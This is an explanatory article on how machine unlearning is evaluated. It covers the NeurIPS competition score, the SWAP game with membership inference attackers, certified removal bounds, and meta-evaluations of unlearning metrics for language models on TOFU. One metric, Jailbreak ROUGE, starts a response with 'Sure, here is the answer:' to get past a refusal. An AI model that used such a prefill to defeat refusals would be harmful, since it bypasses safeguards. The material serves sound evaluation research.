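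An algorithm that reproduced the retrained models' distribution exactly would have a true ε of 0 on every picture and an F of 1, the maximum. Over-forgetting lowers F because a rule can separate two groups of numbers whichever group is higher. If Algorithm B's models always had confidence near 20% on a picture and the retrained models always had confidence near 88%, one threshold would separate them perfectly, and that picture's score would be close to 0.

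Averaging the points can hide serious failures on individual pictures. If one algorithm leaves 100 of the 200 withdrawn pictures with an ε of 0.3 and the other 100 with an ε of 6, its F is just above 0.5. A second algorithm that leaves all 200 pictures with an ε of 0.7 gets an F of exactly 0.5. The first algorithm scores slightly higher, even though half of its users are almost completely exposed. The organisers considered scoring each algorithm by its worst picture instead, but decided against it because many algorithms are similarly bad in the worst case, so the score would hardly distinguish them.

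When Triantafillou and colleagues plotted ε for each picture, the values varied widely for several algorithms. Fine-tuning left several pictures near the top of the scale, while the entry called Forget left very few above 4. Some pictures were hard for all twelve methods compared, but the hardest pictures were largely different for Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the highest F.

### How chance affects the estimate

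With only 512 models in each group, chance alone can produce a fairly large ε̂. Suppose three retrained models and one unlearned model lie above a very high threshold. The formula gives log 3, or about 1.10, and the picture loses three quarters of its points, although four models are very weak evidence of a difference. If the organisers compared one batch of retrained models with another, chance differences like this could keep even retraining below the maximum score. According to the scoring document, the competition would mainly use plain estimates of the error rates, not bounds that hold with high probability.

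Triantafillou and colleagues later checked part of this problem. They chose the strongest rule on one set of models and measured its errors on a fresh set. The F scores rose modestly, so the original procedure had partly fitted its rules to chance patterns, but the order of the algorithms stayed the same.

The score also takes a lot of computation. In the fullest version in the report, each estimate used 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models, and the researchers repeated this up to 20 times. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a company that had to do this before trusting an approximate algorithm would be better off retraining once. F makes sense only for judging an algorithm in advance, in the hope that the result carries over to later withdrawals.

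### Why the accuracy gap gives a different order

Researchers more often use the *accuracy gap*, a distance from retraining that takes much less compute to calculate. It is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. It also gives retraining the best possible value, zero, and it penalises an unlearned model whose accuracy is either above or below the retrained model's.

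In the competition data, retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly and fine-tuned models 93.6%, a gap of 8 percentage points. Fine-tuning also scored poorly on F. But the two measures often didn't match for the other algorithms, and several with similar accuracy gaps had very different F scores. Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the accuracy gap is a poor proxy for unlearning as they define it.

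This can happen because accuracy is an average. If every retrained model gets one withdrawn picture right and a second one wrong, an algorithm whose models always do the reverse has the same 50% accuracy. Its gap is zero, although either picture is enough to tell its models from retrained ones. Accuracy also ignores confidence. A model that gives the right age group a probability of 99% and one that gives it 60% both count as correct, but that difference may be the trace that training left.

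An attack's success rate gives another measure of distance from retraining that takes little compute. Triantafillou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a model's errors on the forget set from its errors on test pictures. If both sets came from the same distribution, the classifier should be right 50% of the time on a retrained model. But the competition's forget set contained faces from only two of the ten age groups, so the classifier might succeed by picking up on age. They therefore measured the gap between its accuracy on an unlearned model and its accuracy on retrained models. This "MIA gap" also seemed to order the entries differently from F, but its confidence intervals were too wide for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion.

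### A game between the algorithm and an attacker

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) dealt with the attacker's built-in biases differently, by designing a test in which any bias cancels out when the algorithm is retraining. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where researchers judge a code by how much better than chance an attacker can do in a precisely defined game. A later version of their paper, *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025).

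One round of the game runs as follows.

1. Divide the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size.
2. Train a model on the retain and forget sets together, then use the algorithm to unlearn the forget set.
3. Flip a coin in secret. Depending on the result, hand the attacker examples from either the forget set or the test set.
4. The attacker, who can query the unlearned model, guesses which set the examples came from.

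The game can also draw some examples more often than others if exposure would harm their owners more. Tu and colleagues made all examples equally likely to be drawn in their experiments.

For a given division s, let p_s(forget) be the probability that the attacker answers "forget set" when the examples really come from it, and p_s(test) the probability of the same answer when they come from the test set. The attacker's *advantage* is

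Adv = | average over all divisions s of ( p_s(forget) − p_s(test) ) |.

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. *Unlearning Quality*, Q, is 1 minus the largest advantage any attacker can achieve in a reasonable running time.

Because of the absolute value, the score also penalizes over-forgetting. If an algorithm drives confidence on the forget set far below normal, an attacker who expects high confidence there will be consistently wrong. Consistently wrong guesses are as informative as consistently right ones, and they count equally against the algorithm.

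### Why retraining scores exactly 1

The proof takes each division of the data, with forget set X and test set Y, and pairs it with the division in which Y is the forget set and X the test set. Retraining uses only the retain set, which is the same in both divisions, so it produces the same distribution of models each time.

The attacker therefore sees the same models both times. Suppose he answers "forget set" with probability x when he sees examples from X, and with probability y when he sees examples from Y. The first division contributes x − y to the average and the second contributes y − x, which add up to zero. Since the two sets are equal in size, every division can be paired this way, so the average is zero for any attacker, however biased or clever. Advantage cannot be negative, so no algorithm can score above retraining.

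The proof relies only on the fact that retrained models don't depend on which of the two sets was the forget set. The same is true of an algorithm that resets every parameter to a random value, so it also scores 1. Q measures whether the model treats the forget set like data it never saw, and a model with random parameters treats all data that way. F would penalise this model because its outputs differ from a retrained model's. An algorithm's Q therefore means little until one has also checked the model's utility.

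The proof also depends on the random division. Tu and colleagues say their theoretical results no longer hold if the forget set comes from a particular part of the data, such as a single class. The proof would therefore not cover the competition's own forget set, which has two age groups.

### Swapping the forget and test sets

Nobody can run the game on every possible division, so Tu and colleagues propose the *SWAP test*, which uses one division and its mirror image. The cancellation works for a single pair, so retraining still has an advantage of exactly zero.

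They illustrate it with six examples, which are pictures here. An attacker estimates the probability that each picture is in the forget set and answers "forget set" if his estimate is at least 0.5. For a retrained model, his estimates for pictures 1 to 6 are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, so he answers "forget set" for pictures 1, 5 and 6. The retrained model has seen none of the six, so his answers depend only on how the pictures look. One approximate algorithm leaves a weak trace, which raises his estimate by 0.1 for every picture in the forget set. A second leaves a stronger trace, which raises it by 0.2.

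The table gives the share of each set that the attacker assigns to the forget set.

| | Forgetting 1–3: forget set, test set | Forgetting 4–6: forget set, test set | Average difference (advantage) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak trace | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Strong trace | 3/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For retraining, the differences are −1/3 and +1/3, which cancel because the attacker's preference for pictures 1, 5 and 6 hurts him in one division as much as it helps him in the other. Under the weak trace, his estimate for picture 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when it is in the forget set, and he names it only then. The differences become 0 and +1/3, so the advantage is 1/6. The strong trace also pushes picture 3 over the threshold, which doubles the advantage to 1/3.

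Running the attack once and subtracting the accuracy it achieves on a retrained model would be simpler, but the result would depend on which pictures were withdrawn. When the forget set is pictures 4 to 6, the attacker gets four of the six pictures right against all three methods. Subtraction then gives zero for both approximate algorithms, so they look as good as retraining. When the forget set is pictures 1 to 3, the attacker gets two right against retraining, three against the weak trace and four against the strong one, so subtraction puts the algorithms in the correct order.

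The single division causes this failure. Over both divisions, the attacker's average accuracy against retraining is exactly 50%, so there is no bias to subtract. Subtraction also brings back the original problem if the sign is kept, because an algorithm on which the attack does worse than on retraining would again appear to beat retraining.

Two independent random divisions can't replace the swap, because some examples will probably be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. Tu and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps a list of these examples, asks for new examples until a listed one comes up, and answers with the set it belongs to. This attacker never looks at the model, yet has an advantage of 1 even against retraining. A swap prevents this attack because every example changes sets, so there are none to list.

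The swap requires training a new original model for the second division, using the examples that served as test data in the first. The test can therefore evaluate an algorithm, but not a model that a company has already trained and put to use.

### The link to certified removal

*Certified removal* is essentially the (ε, δ) definition, with the requirement that it hold for every retain set and forget set in the data. Tu and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this guarantee has

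Q ≥ (4 − 4δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1.

The proof replaces unlearned models with retrained ones. Under the guarantee, this changes how often the attacker answers "forget set" by at most τ = 1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1) for forget-set examples, and by at most τ for test examples. Since his advantage against retrained models is zero, his advantage against unlearned ones is at most 2τ.

With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 guarantees a Q of at least 0.90, and an ε of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.51. Once ε passes log 3, or about 1.10, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. A high Q against a few attacks also doesn't ensure that ε is small.

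Tu and colleagues tested the link between ε and the advantage on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using an unlearning algorithm with a known guarantee. As ε fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the algorithm's measured advantage fell as expected, from 0.010 to 0.003, compared with 0.002 for retraining. The algorithm's values were far below the theorem's upper limits of 0.76 and 0.30.

No such guarantees were available for neural networks, so the experiments used models trained with differential privacy. Such a model meets the definition of unlearning without any unlearning step, because no single example affected it much. Image classifiers were trained with ε set to 50, 150 and 600, and also without privacy protection. For every approximate algorithm, Q fell steadily as ε grew. This result is sensible, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, which guarantees nothing even at an ε of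 50.

In experiments at the same privacy settings, Q ranked retraining first every time, but two rival scores did not. One was 1 minus the attack's AUC, which put four approximate algorithms slightly above retraining at an ε of 50. The other came from the interclass confusion test, in which researchers swap some labels between two classes, train a model on the mislabeled examples, unlearn them and look for leftover confusion. This score put SSD, the algorithm that shrinks the parameters most important to the forget set, above retraining at all three privacy settings.

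### How consistent the rankings were

Tu and colleagues say that Q ranks the algorithms in a consistent or mostly consistent order across settings. Their experiments used small image classifiers and four existing membership inference attacks. They tested algorithms already described, as well as SalUn, which trains on wrong labels but changes only the parameters that matter most to the forget set, and two methods that change only the network's final layer. The table shows some of their results for Q. The first four columns are for CIFAR10, and a dash means there is no result for that combination.

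| | Privacy training, ε = 600 | No privacy training | A tenth of the data | Forgetting 40% of the training data | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 | – | – |
| SSD | 0.981 | 0.888 | 0.975 | 0.837 | 0.923 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.942 | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.908 | 0.606 |
| SalUn | 0.945 | 0.689 | 0.476 | 0.895 | 0.697 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.953 | 0.628 | 0.124 | 0.684 | 0.669 |
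| Retraining the final layer | 0.939 | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.939 | 0.574 | 0.131 | 0.394 | 0.462 |
| No unlearning | 0.932 | 0.587 | – | – | – |

Retraining comes first wherever it was measured, and SSD leads the approximate algorithms in four of the five columns. The order below SSD is much less stable. Among the approximate algorithms, gradient ascent comes second with privacy training at an ε of 600 and last on a tenth of the data, while Fisher forgetting ranges from first to fourth.

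Some of these changes may be noise. Fisher forgetting scores 0.791 ± 0.020 in the experiment on dataset size and 0.904 ± 0.046 in the experiment on the share of data forgotten, for what appears to be the same setting. That difference is larger than the gap between Fisher forgetting and SalUn in most columns. The results support the claim that SSD usually beats the others on this score, but not a full ranking.

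### The limit of a finite set of attacks

Without privacy training, a model that had not been unlearned scored 0.587, more than half of the available score, even though it kept all of the forget set's influence. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks. Q is supposed to reflect the best possible attacker, but they could only take the best of four.

All four attacks also evaluate one example at a time. The game allows an attacker to look at many examples before answering, which could help a lot when the examples are related, such as pictures from a web page that are either all in the training data or all absent from it. Tu and colleagues knew of no existing attack that does this.

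The competition's F has the same limit. Apart from errors due to chance, the strongest rule the organisers try gives only a lower bound on ε, and a rule they didn't try might give a much higher one. Likewise, the best measured advantage is a lower bound on the true advantage, so a measured Q can be too high but, apart from chance errors, not too low. These bounds are a weak basis for ranking. If attacks show that one algorithm's ε is at least 0.4 and another's is at least 0.8, the true values could still be 3 and 1, which would reverse the ranking.

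F can rank algorithms in the wrong order, as in this invented example. Suppose that retrained models have either high or low confidence on each of two withdrawn pictures, with equal chances and independently. Algorithm C's models also have high confidence on each picture half of the time, but always on exactly one of the two. Their confidence on each picture taken alone matches retraining perfectly, so with enough models C gets an F of 1. But half of the retrained models have the same confidence on both pictures, and C's models never do, so no finite ε can satisfy the definition with δ = 0. Algorithm D only shifts the confidence on each picture a little, independently, with an ε of 0.6 for each. It gets an F of 0.5, and its overall ε is at most 1.2 if the models differ in no other way. F ranks C above D, even though D is far closer to retraining.

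The competition's experience suggests that the attacks miss a larger share of the leakage for some algorithms than for others, which makes the error matter more. Without the double-threshold rules, algorithms with tightly clustered outputs would have looked closer to retraining than they were, while other algorithms' scores would have changed little or not at all. The organisers stopped at two thresholds because more complicated rules might fit chance patterns in the samples. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite Hayes and colleagues, who found that attacks tailored to each example were much stronger than those in earlier unlearning papers, and that those papers had overestimated how well the algorithms protected privacy.

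Adding attacks can only raise the lower bounds, and each addition may change the ranking. Proving that one algorithm is better than another also requires an upper bound. If an attack shows that one algorithm's ε is at least 2 and a proof shows that another's is at most 1, the second is better by the definition, and no future attack can reverse that. Most approximate algorithms for neural networks have no such proof.

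## How can we test whether the metric itself deserves trust?

Without proofs, a ranking of approximate algorithms is only as reliable as the metric behind it. Researchers can check a metric by *meta-evaluation*, which means running it on models whose training history they know and comparing its scores with that history. If they trained some models on a set of facts and others without those facts, a good metric's scores should separate the two groups.

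*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested 12 metrics for language models in this way. The shared software library of the same name runs and evaluates unlearning algorithms, and the NeurIPS version includes 13 of them. Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 models so that others can test new metrics on them.

### The task and the twelve metrics

The test uses TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from TOFU. The forget set is the 400 pairs about 20 of the authors. The model is Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters.

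Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and a *higher* score means that more of the knowledge remains, which is the reverse of UnleScore.

Extraction Strength measures how much of an answer the model must see before it can finish the rest exactly. If the answer has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model needs the first k of them,

Extraction Strength = 1 − k/n.

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest scores 0.75. Exact Memorization measures how often the model correctly predicts the next token of the answer when given all the correct tokens before it.

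Truth Ratio compares the probability that the model assigns to a reworded correct answer, p_true, with the probability it assigns to a similar but wrong answer, p_false:

Truth Ratio = p_true / (p_true + p_false).

A model with no preference between the two scores 0.5.

Probability is the probability the model gives to the original answer, and Paraphrased Probability is the probability it gives to a reworded one. ROUGE measures how much the wording of the model's own answer overlaps with the correct answer. Paraphrased ROUGE does the same with reworded text, and Jailbreak ROUGE measures the overlap after starting the model's response with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past a refusal.

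The other four metrics are membership inference attacks. Their score is the AUC for distinguishing the forget set from similar questions and answers that the model never saw. LOSS uses the model's error on the text. ZLib adjusts that error for how much a compression program can shrink the text. MinK uses only the least likely tokens, and MinK++ also adjusts for how likely other tokens were in the same position.

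### Faithfulness

Dorna and colleagues call a metric *faithful* if it gives higher scores to models that have the target knowledge than to models that lack it. To measure faithfulness, they trained 60 versions of the model.

The 30 models in the positive pool learned about the 20 authors, ten from the original questions and answers, ten from reworded answers and ten from biographies. The 30 models in the negative pool never saw the correct facts. Ten trained on the retain set alone, ten also trained on the 400 questions with wrong answers, and ten also trained on biographies of real celebrities. Within each group of ten, the models differed in learning rate and length of training.

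The models with wrong answers make the test harder. Suppose the correct answer is "The author was born in Lima in 1962" and a model from the negative pool outputs "The author was born in Oslo in 1962". Seven of the eight words match, so ROUGE is high even though the model has no knowledge of the birthplace.

The faithfulness of a metric m is

Faithfulness = AUC(m(positive pool), m(negative pool)),

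the probability that a random model from the positive pool scores higher than a random one from the negative pool. Dorna and colleagues also found, for each metric, the threshold that classified the 60 models most accurately. They used it in the next test to decide which models the metric counts as unlearned.

### Robustness to changes in the model

The second test used about 400 unlearned models from eight algorithms. Dorna and colleagues first dropped every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, because nobody would use it. For each metric, they then dropped the models that still scored above its threshold. The remaining models work well and appear, by that metric, to have forgotten the 20 authors. This selection depends on the metric, so two metrics may have been tested on quite different models.

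They then changed the models in two ways. *Quantization* stores each parameter with less precision to save memory, here with 4 bits. It adds no information about the authors, yet *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that it can bring apparently forgotten knowledge back. If a score rises after quantization, Dorna and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was in the model all along and the metric had missed it. They measure stability as

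Q = min(score before / score after, 1).

If quantization raises a score from 0.1 to 0.2, Q is 0.5. If the score falls or stays the same, Q is 1.

The formula printed in the paper inverts the ratio, which would penalise a fall instead of a rise. But the paper's definition of robustness and the plots in its appendix both treat rises as the failure. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) also restates the formula as the "before" value divided by the "after" value.

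*Relearning* trains the model on the whole forget set again for one epoch. Scores should rise this time, so Dorna and colleagues compare the rise with that of a retrained model, which is meeting the authors for the first time:

R = min(rise in the retrained model / rise in the unlearned model, 1).

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. An unlearned model that learns faster than a model new to the material probably still had some of the knowledge.

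Both formulas assume that a metric should detect knowledge hidden in the model as well as knowledge that appears in its answers. That assumption suits a company that must remove the knowledge. If the aim is only to stop a model from giving certain answers, a low ROUGE score before quantization and a high one afterwards can both be correct.

Dorna and colleagues tried a third change, reading the model's predictions from a middle layer instead of the last one. Nearly every metric scored 0.99 or 1.00 on it, so they left it out.

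### Combining the results

Dorna and colleagues combine two numbers a and b by taking their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is closer to the smaller one. Extraction Strength has a Q of 0.95 and an R of 0.68, which gives a robustness of 0.79. Combining this with its faithfulness of 0.92 gives an overall score of 0.85. The table shows the preprint's results for all twelve metrics.

| | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Robustness | Overall |
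|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
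| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Truth Ratio is the most faithful metric, but its robustness is only 0.59. Three of the four membership inference attacks are almost as faithful, but all four rank at the bottom for robustness. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues rank Extraction Strength first but add that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

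Small differences in faithfulness mean little. With 30 models in each pool, the usual approximation gives an AUC of 0.92 a standard error of about 0.04, assuming the models are independent. But the models share only six training sets, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The test can show that Extraction Strength beats ROUGE at this task, but not that Truth Ratio beats Extraction Strength.

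The overall score also overrates unfaithful metrics. A metric that gives every model the same score is useless, but it has a faithfulness of 0.5, the AUC of guessing. If its robustness counts as 1 because its score never changes, the harmonic mean of the two is 0.67, slightly higher than for LOSS and well above MinK++. Rescaling faithfulness so that guessing counts as 0 would fix this. Extraction Strength would still come first, but Paraphrased Probability would fall from joint third place to last.

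### A score based on the model's internal activity

All twelve metrics use only the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues proposed the Unlearning Depth Score to check the model's internals for knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs.

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers for the next layer to use. *Activation patching* copies these numbers from one model into another partway through processing and measures how the second model's predictions change. Lee and colleagues always copy into the original model, because it contains the facts and can use any trace of them in the copied numbers.

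The method has two stages, which Lee and colleagues repeat at every layer for each question.

1. Copy the numbers from the retrained model into the original. Record how far this lowers the log-probability of the key words in the answer, and call the drop d_ret. A large drop means that the original model has knowledge at this layer that the retrained model lacks. Ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.
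2. Copy the numbers from the unlearned model instead, and call the drop d_unl. If unlearning erased the knowledge at this layer, d_unl should be as large as d_ret. If the knowledge is intact, d_unl should be close to zero.

The share erased at a layer is d_unl / d_ret, clipped to between 0 and 1. A question's score is the average of these shares across layers, weighted by d_ret, and the model's score is the average across all questions. A higher score means more complete removal, which is not true of the twelve metrics above.

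In one example, Lee and colleagues examined a model that an algorithm had trained to answer "I don't know". At layer 13, copying from the retrained model lowered the log-probability of the key words, "historical fiction", by 1.299, but copying from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.299, so the share erased was 23%. The score over all layers was 0.209, which means that most of the knowledge remained. The Logit Lens, an existing method that converts each layer's numbers directly into words, gave the same example an erasure score of 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change the form in which a model stores a fact, so that the Logit Lens can't decode it although the later layers of the original model still can.

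### Testing the new score against 19 others

Lee and colleagues compared their Unlearning Depth Score with OpenUnlearning's 12 metrics and 7 others. Four of the seven were versions of the membership inference attacks that measure the distance from a retrained model. The other three, like the Unlearning Depth Score, used the model's internal activity or parameters. They tested all 20 metrics on TOFU with the same type of model, using two pools of unlearned models, one of 30 and one of 150, from eight algorithms.

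They also changed the robustness formulas. Quantization can damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the model knows the answer. OpenUnlearning's formula treats such a fall as perfect stability. Theirs penalises changes in both directions:

Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before).

For relearning, the new formula compares the unlearned model's rise with the retrained model's in the same way, so an unlearned model that relearns too slowly also counts against the metric.

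The Unlearning Depth Score ranked first with an overall score of 0.951 (0.971 for faithfulness and 0.932 for robustness), followed by the Logit Lens at 0.902 and Extraction Strength at 0.875. The Unlearning Depth Score had an advantage over Extraction Strength because it uses a retrained model as a reference. But the four attacks that also used this reference scored only 0.69 to 0.79 overall, so the reference alone doesn't explain the result.

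The score can't exceed 1, so it can't distinguish over-forgetting from perfect removal, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs a retrained model, which companies rarely have. Lee and colleagues suggest using the second stage alone in that case, and found that this hardly changed the order of their 150 models (a rank correlation of 0.994). But the second stage alone isn't capped at the retrained model's level, so an algorithm that over-forgets could again outscore retraining.

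An average score can also hide large differences between question types. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

### A different winner for models that use images

In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They compared 13 metrics on MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the correct answer, had the highest overall score at 0.950, followed by ROUGE at 0.921 and Truth Ratio at 0.896. The KS-Test, which compares the distribution of Truth Ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained model, was the most faithful metric at 0.991, but its lower robustness of 0.804 put it fourth overall.

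Neither paper compared the two winners, BLEU and Extraction Strength, because the 13 metrics didn't include Extraction Strength and OpenUnlearning's 12 didn't include BLEU. So this result doesn't show that BLEU is better for such models. Metrics that appear in more than one study are more informative. Each cell below gives faithfulness, then robustness.

| | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
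|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92, 0.79 | 0.891, 0.859 | – |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95, 0.59 | 0.947, 0.379 | 0.814, 0.996 |
| Probability | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.816, 0.757 | 0.924, 0.853 |
| ROUGE | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.722, 0.333 | 0.870, 0.978 |
| LOSS | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.902, 0.668 | 0.813, 0.821 |
| MinK++ | 0.81, 0.48 | 0.816, 0.579 | 0.586, 0.426 |

Faithfulness is fairly stable between the two studies on TOFU, where no metric's score changed by more than about 0.08. Robustness is much less stable. Chen and colleagues found Truth Ratio to be the most robust of the 13 metrics, while Lee and colleagues found it to be one of the least robust.

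LOSS had a Q of 0.48 in OpenUnlearning and 0.935 in the study by Lee and colleagues, and changes to the formulas explain only part of the difference. For any single model, a Q of q under the old formula becomes at most 2q / (1 + q) under the new one. If both studies average over models, the same models could have reached at most about 0.65, so the models or the way of computing the attack must have differed. One possible reason is that Dorna and colleagues tested quantization only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantization restores the most knowledge. Their finding that membership inference attacks are fragile under quantization may therefore apply mainly to such models.

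The high robustness in the image-and-text study may have another explanation. When Chen and colleagues compared algorithms on the same benchmark, the original model scored 0.687 on their combined measure of forgetting and the retrained model scored 0.696. If the target knowledge made so little difference to most outputs, quantization and relearning may have had little to restore, and almost any metric would have looked stable.

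A meta-evaluation supports a metric only for the type of task, model and intervention it tested. Extraction Strength was the best of OpenUnlearning's twelve metrics in both studies on TOFU, which is a good reason to prefer it for similar question-and-answer tasks with a small language model. For an age predictor, researchers would need to build new pools of models and repeat the meta-evaluation.

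### Three meanings of "robust"

Wang and colleagues call UnleScore robust because retained examples had scores in a narrow band. Dorna and colleagues call a metric robust if its result for a model still holds after quantization and relearning. A ranking needs a third kind of robustness, in which the order of the algorithms stays the same under reasonable changes to the evaluation, such as new random seeds or a different attack. When the NeurIPS organisers measured their attack's errors on fresh models, the order of the entries stayed the same, which is some evidence of this kind of robustness.

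A metric can be robust in the second sense but not the third. Suppose two unlearned models have Extraction Strengths of 0.20 and 0.21, and quantization changes them to 0.22 and 0.21. By OpenUnlearning's formula, the average Q is high, about 0.95, but the models' order has reversed. If quantization instead doubled both scores, Q would be only 0.5, but the order would stay the same.

An earlier meta-evaluation by Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the designers of UnleScore, came closer to testing whether a metric's ranking holds after an intervention. As Dorna and colleagues describe it, the evaluation measured the linear correlation between a metric's scores before and after each intervention. If an intervention doubles every score, this correlation is still 1. Dorna and colleagues preferred to compare scores with a retrained model, which tests whether the scores before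 the intervention were right but not whether the ranking holds.

Robustness to one intervention also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models' weaknesses differ substantially between relearning on related data and fine-tuning on unrelated data, although both attacks change the model's parameters.

### Why telling the extremes apart doesn't establish an order

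OpenUnlearning tests a metric's faithfulness by checking how well it separates models that fully learned the facts from models that never saw them. Most models in a ranking fall between these extremes, and a metric can separate the extremes perfectly but still rank the models in between incorrectly.

Extraction Strength and Exact Memorization, the two best metrics in OpenUnlearning, can disagree in this way. For example, an answer might have ten words, with one token per word, and four models might each predict some of those words correctly when given all the correct preceding words.

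| | Extraction Strength | Exact Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| All ten words right | 1 | 1 |
| Only the last word wrong | 0 | 0.9 |
| Only the first five words wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten words wrong | 0 | 0 |

Both metrics separate the model that reproduces the whole answer from the one that reproduces none of it. But by Extraction Strength, the model with one wrong word has forgotten everything, because it can't complete the answer exactly no matter how many of the first words it is given. By Exact Memorization, it has forgotten less than the model with five wrong words. An algorithm that damages only the end of each answer would therefore rank high on one metric and low on the other, and the faithfulness test can't show which ranking is right.

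A graded test, like those for UnleScore and IAM, would provide evidence about the order.

Lee and colleagues tested the Unlearning Depth Score on models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For models with 1 billion parameters, the scores were 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, and the order was the same at 3 and 8 billion. The last score is 1 by construction, because that model served as the retrained reference. The others rise roughly in proportion to the omitted share of the forget set.

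However, each fact in this test was either fully in the training data or absent from it. A metric that only labeled each fact "known" or "unknown" would also give averages of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and would pass. The test shows that the score reflects how many facts are missing, but not that it measures how much of a single fact remains after an algorithm has weakened it.

A stricter version could vary how many times each fact appears in training, and rotate the facts so that easy ones don't all appear the same number of times. This would test whether a metric correctly ranks different degrees of knowledge of the same fact, and whether equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in exposure. But, as in the graded tests of UnleScore and IAM, all the models would still come from ordinary training rather than unlearning.

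Researchers could also test a metric's ranking on models that unlearning algorithms have produced. They could compare how a metric that needs little compute ranks the algorithms with a measure of distance from retraining that needs more, as Triantafillou and colleagues did when they checked the accuracy gap against F.

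## Can an algorithm score well while the data's influence remains?

Wang and colleagues tested this on their own metric, UnleScore. They took an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, relabelled every airplane picture as a car, and trained the model a little further on the relabelled pictures. Its confidence in the label "airplane" for those pictures fell, so their UnleScores rose above those of the retained classes, as they would after real unlearning. But the extra training only taught the model a new label for the pictures, without removing what it had learned from them.

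The trick showed up only in the scores of the retained pictures. These scores normally fall in a narrow range, but they spread widely with no clear peak because the model had become worse at recognising cars. A second version, which gave each airplane a random label, did less damage, and only a small group of retained pictures had unusual scores.

Checking the retained scores therefore detects clumsy relabelling, but an algorithm that changed only the outputs for airplanes would pass. Some standard approximate algorithms also train on wrong labels. One of them, SalUn, leaves most of the parameters unchanged, which should reduce the side effects that made the relabelling detectable.

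Researchers can look for leftover influence with stronger attacks, reworded questions, or small changes to the model's parameters. If a stronger test lowers every algorithm's score by the same amount, the weaker test still ranks them correctly. But the ranking can reverse if some algorithms get more of their score than others from changing the model's outputs without removing the data's influence.

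### Leakage that an average hides

Many unlearning papers use a membership inference attack that applies the same rule to every example. Suppose 100 people withdraw their pictures. A model retrained without them has a confidence, on the logit scale, of 0.1 for the hardest face, 0.2 for the next and so on up to 10.0 for the easiest. An incomplete unlearning algorithm leaves each value 0.05 higher. The attacker must distinguish the withdrawn faces from 100 unseen ones, whose values also run from 0.1 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. The best single threshold classifies only 101 of the 200 faces correctly, or 50.5%, so unlearning looks almost perfect. An attacker who knows what a retrained model would output for each face classifies all 200 correctly.

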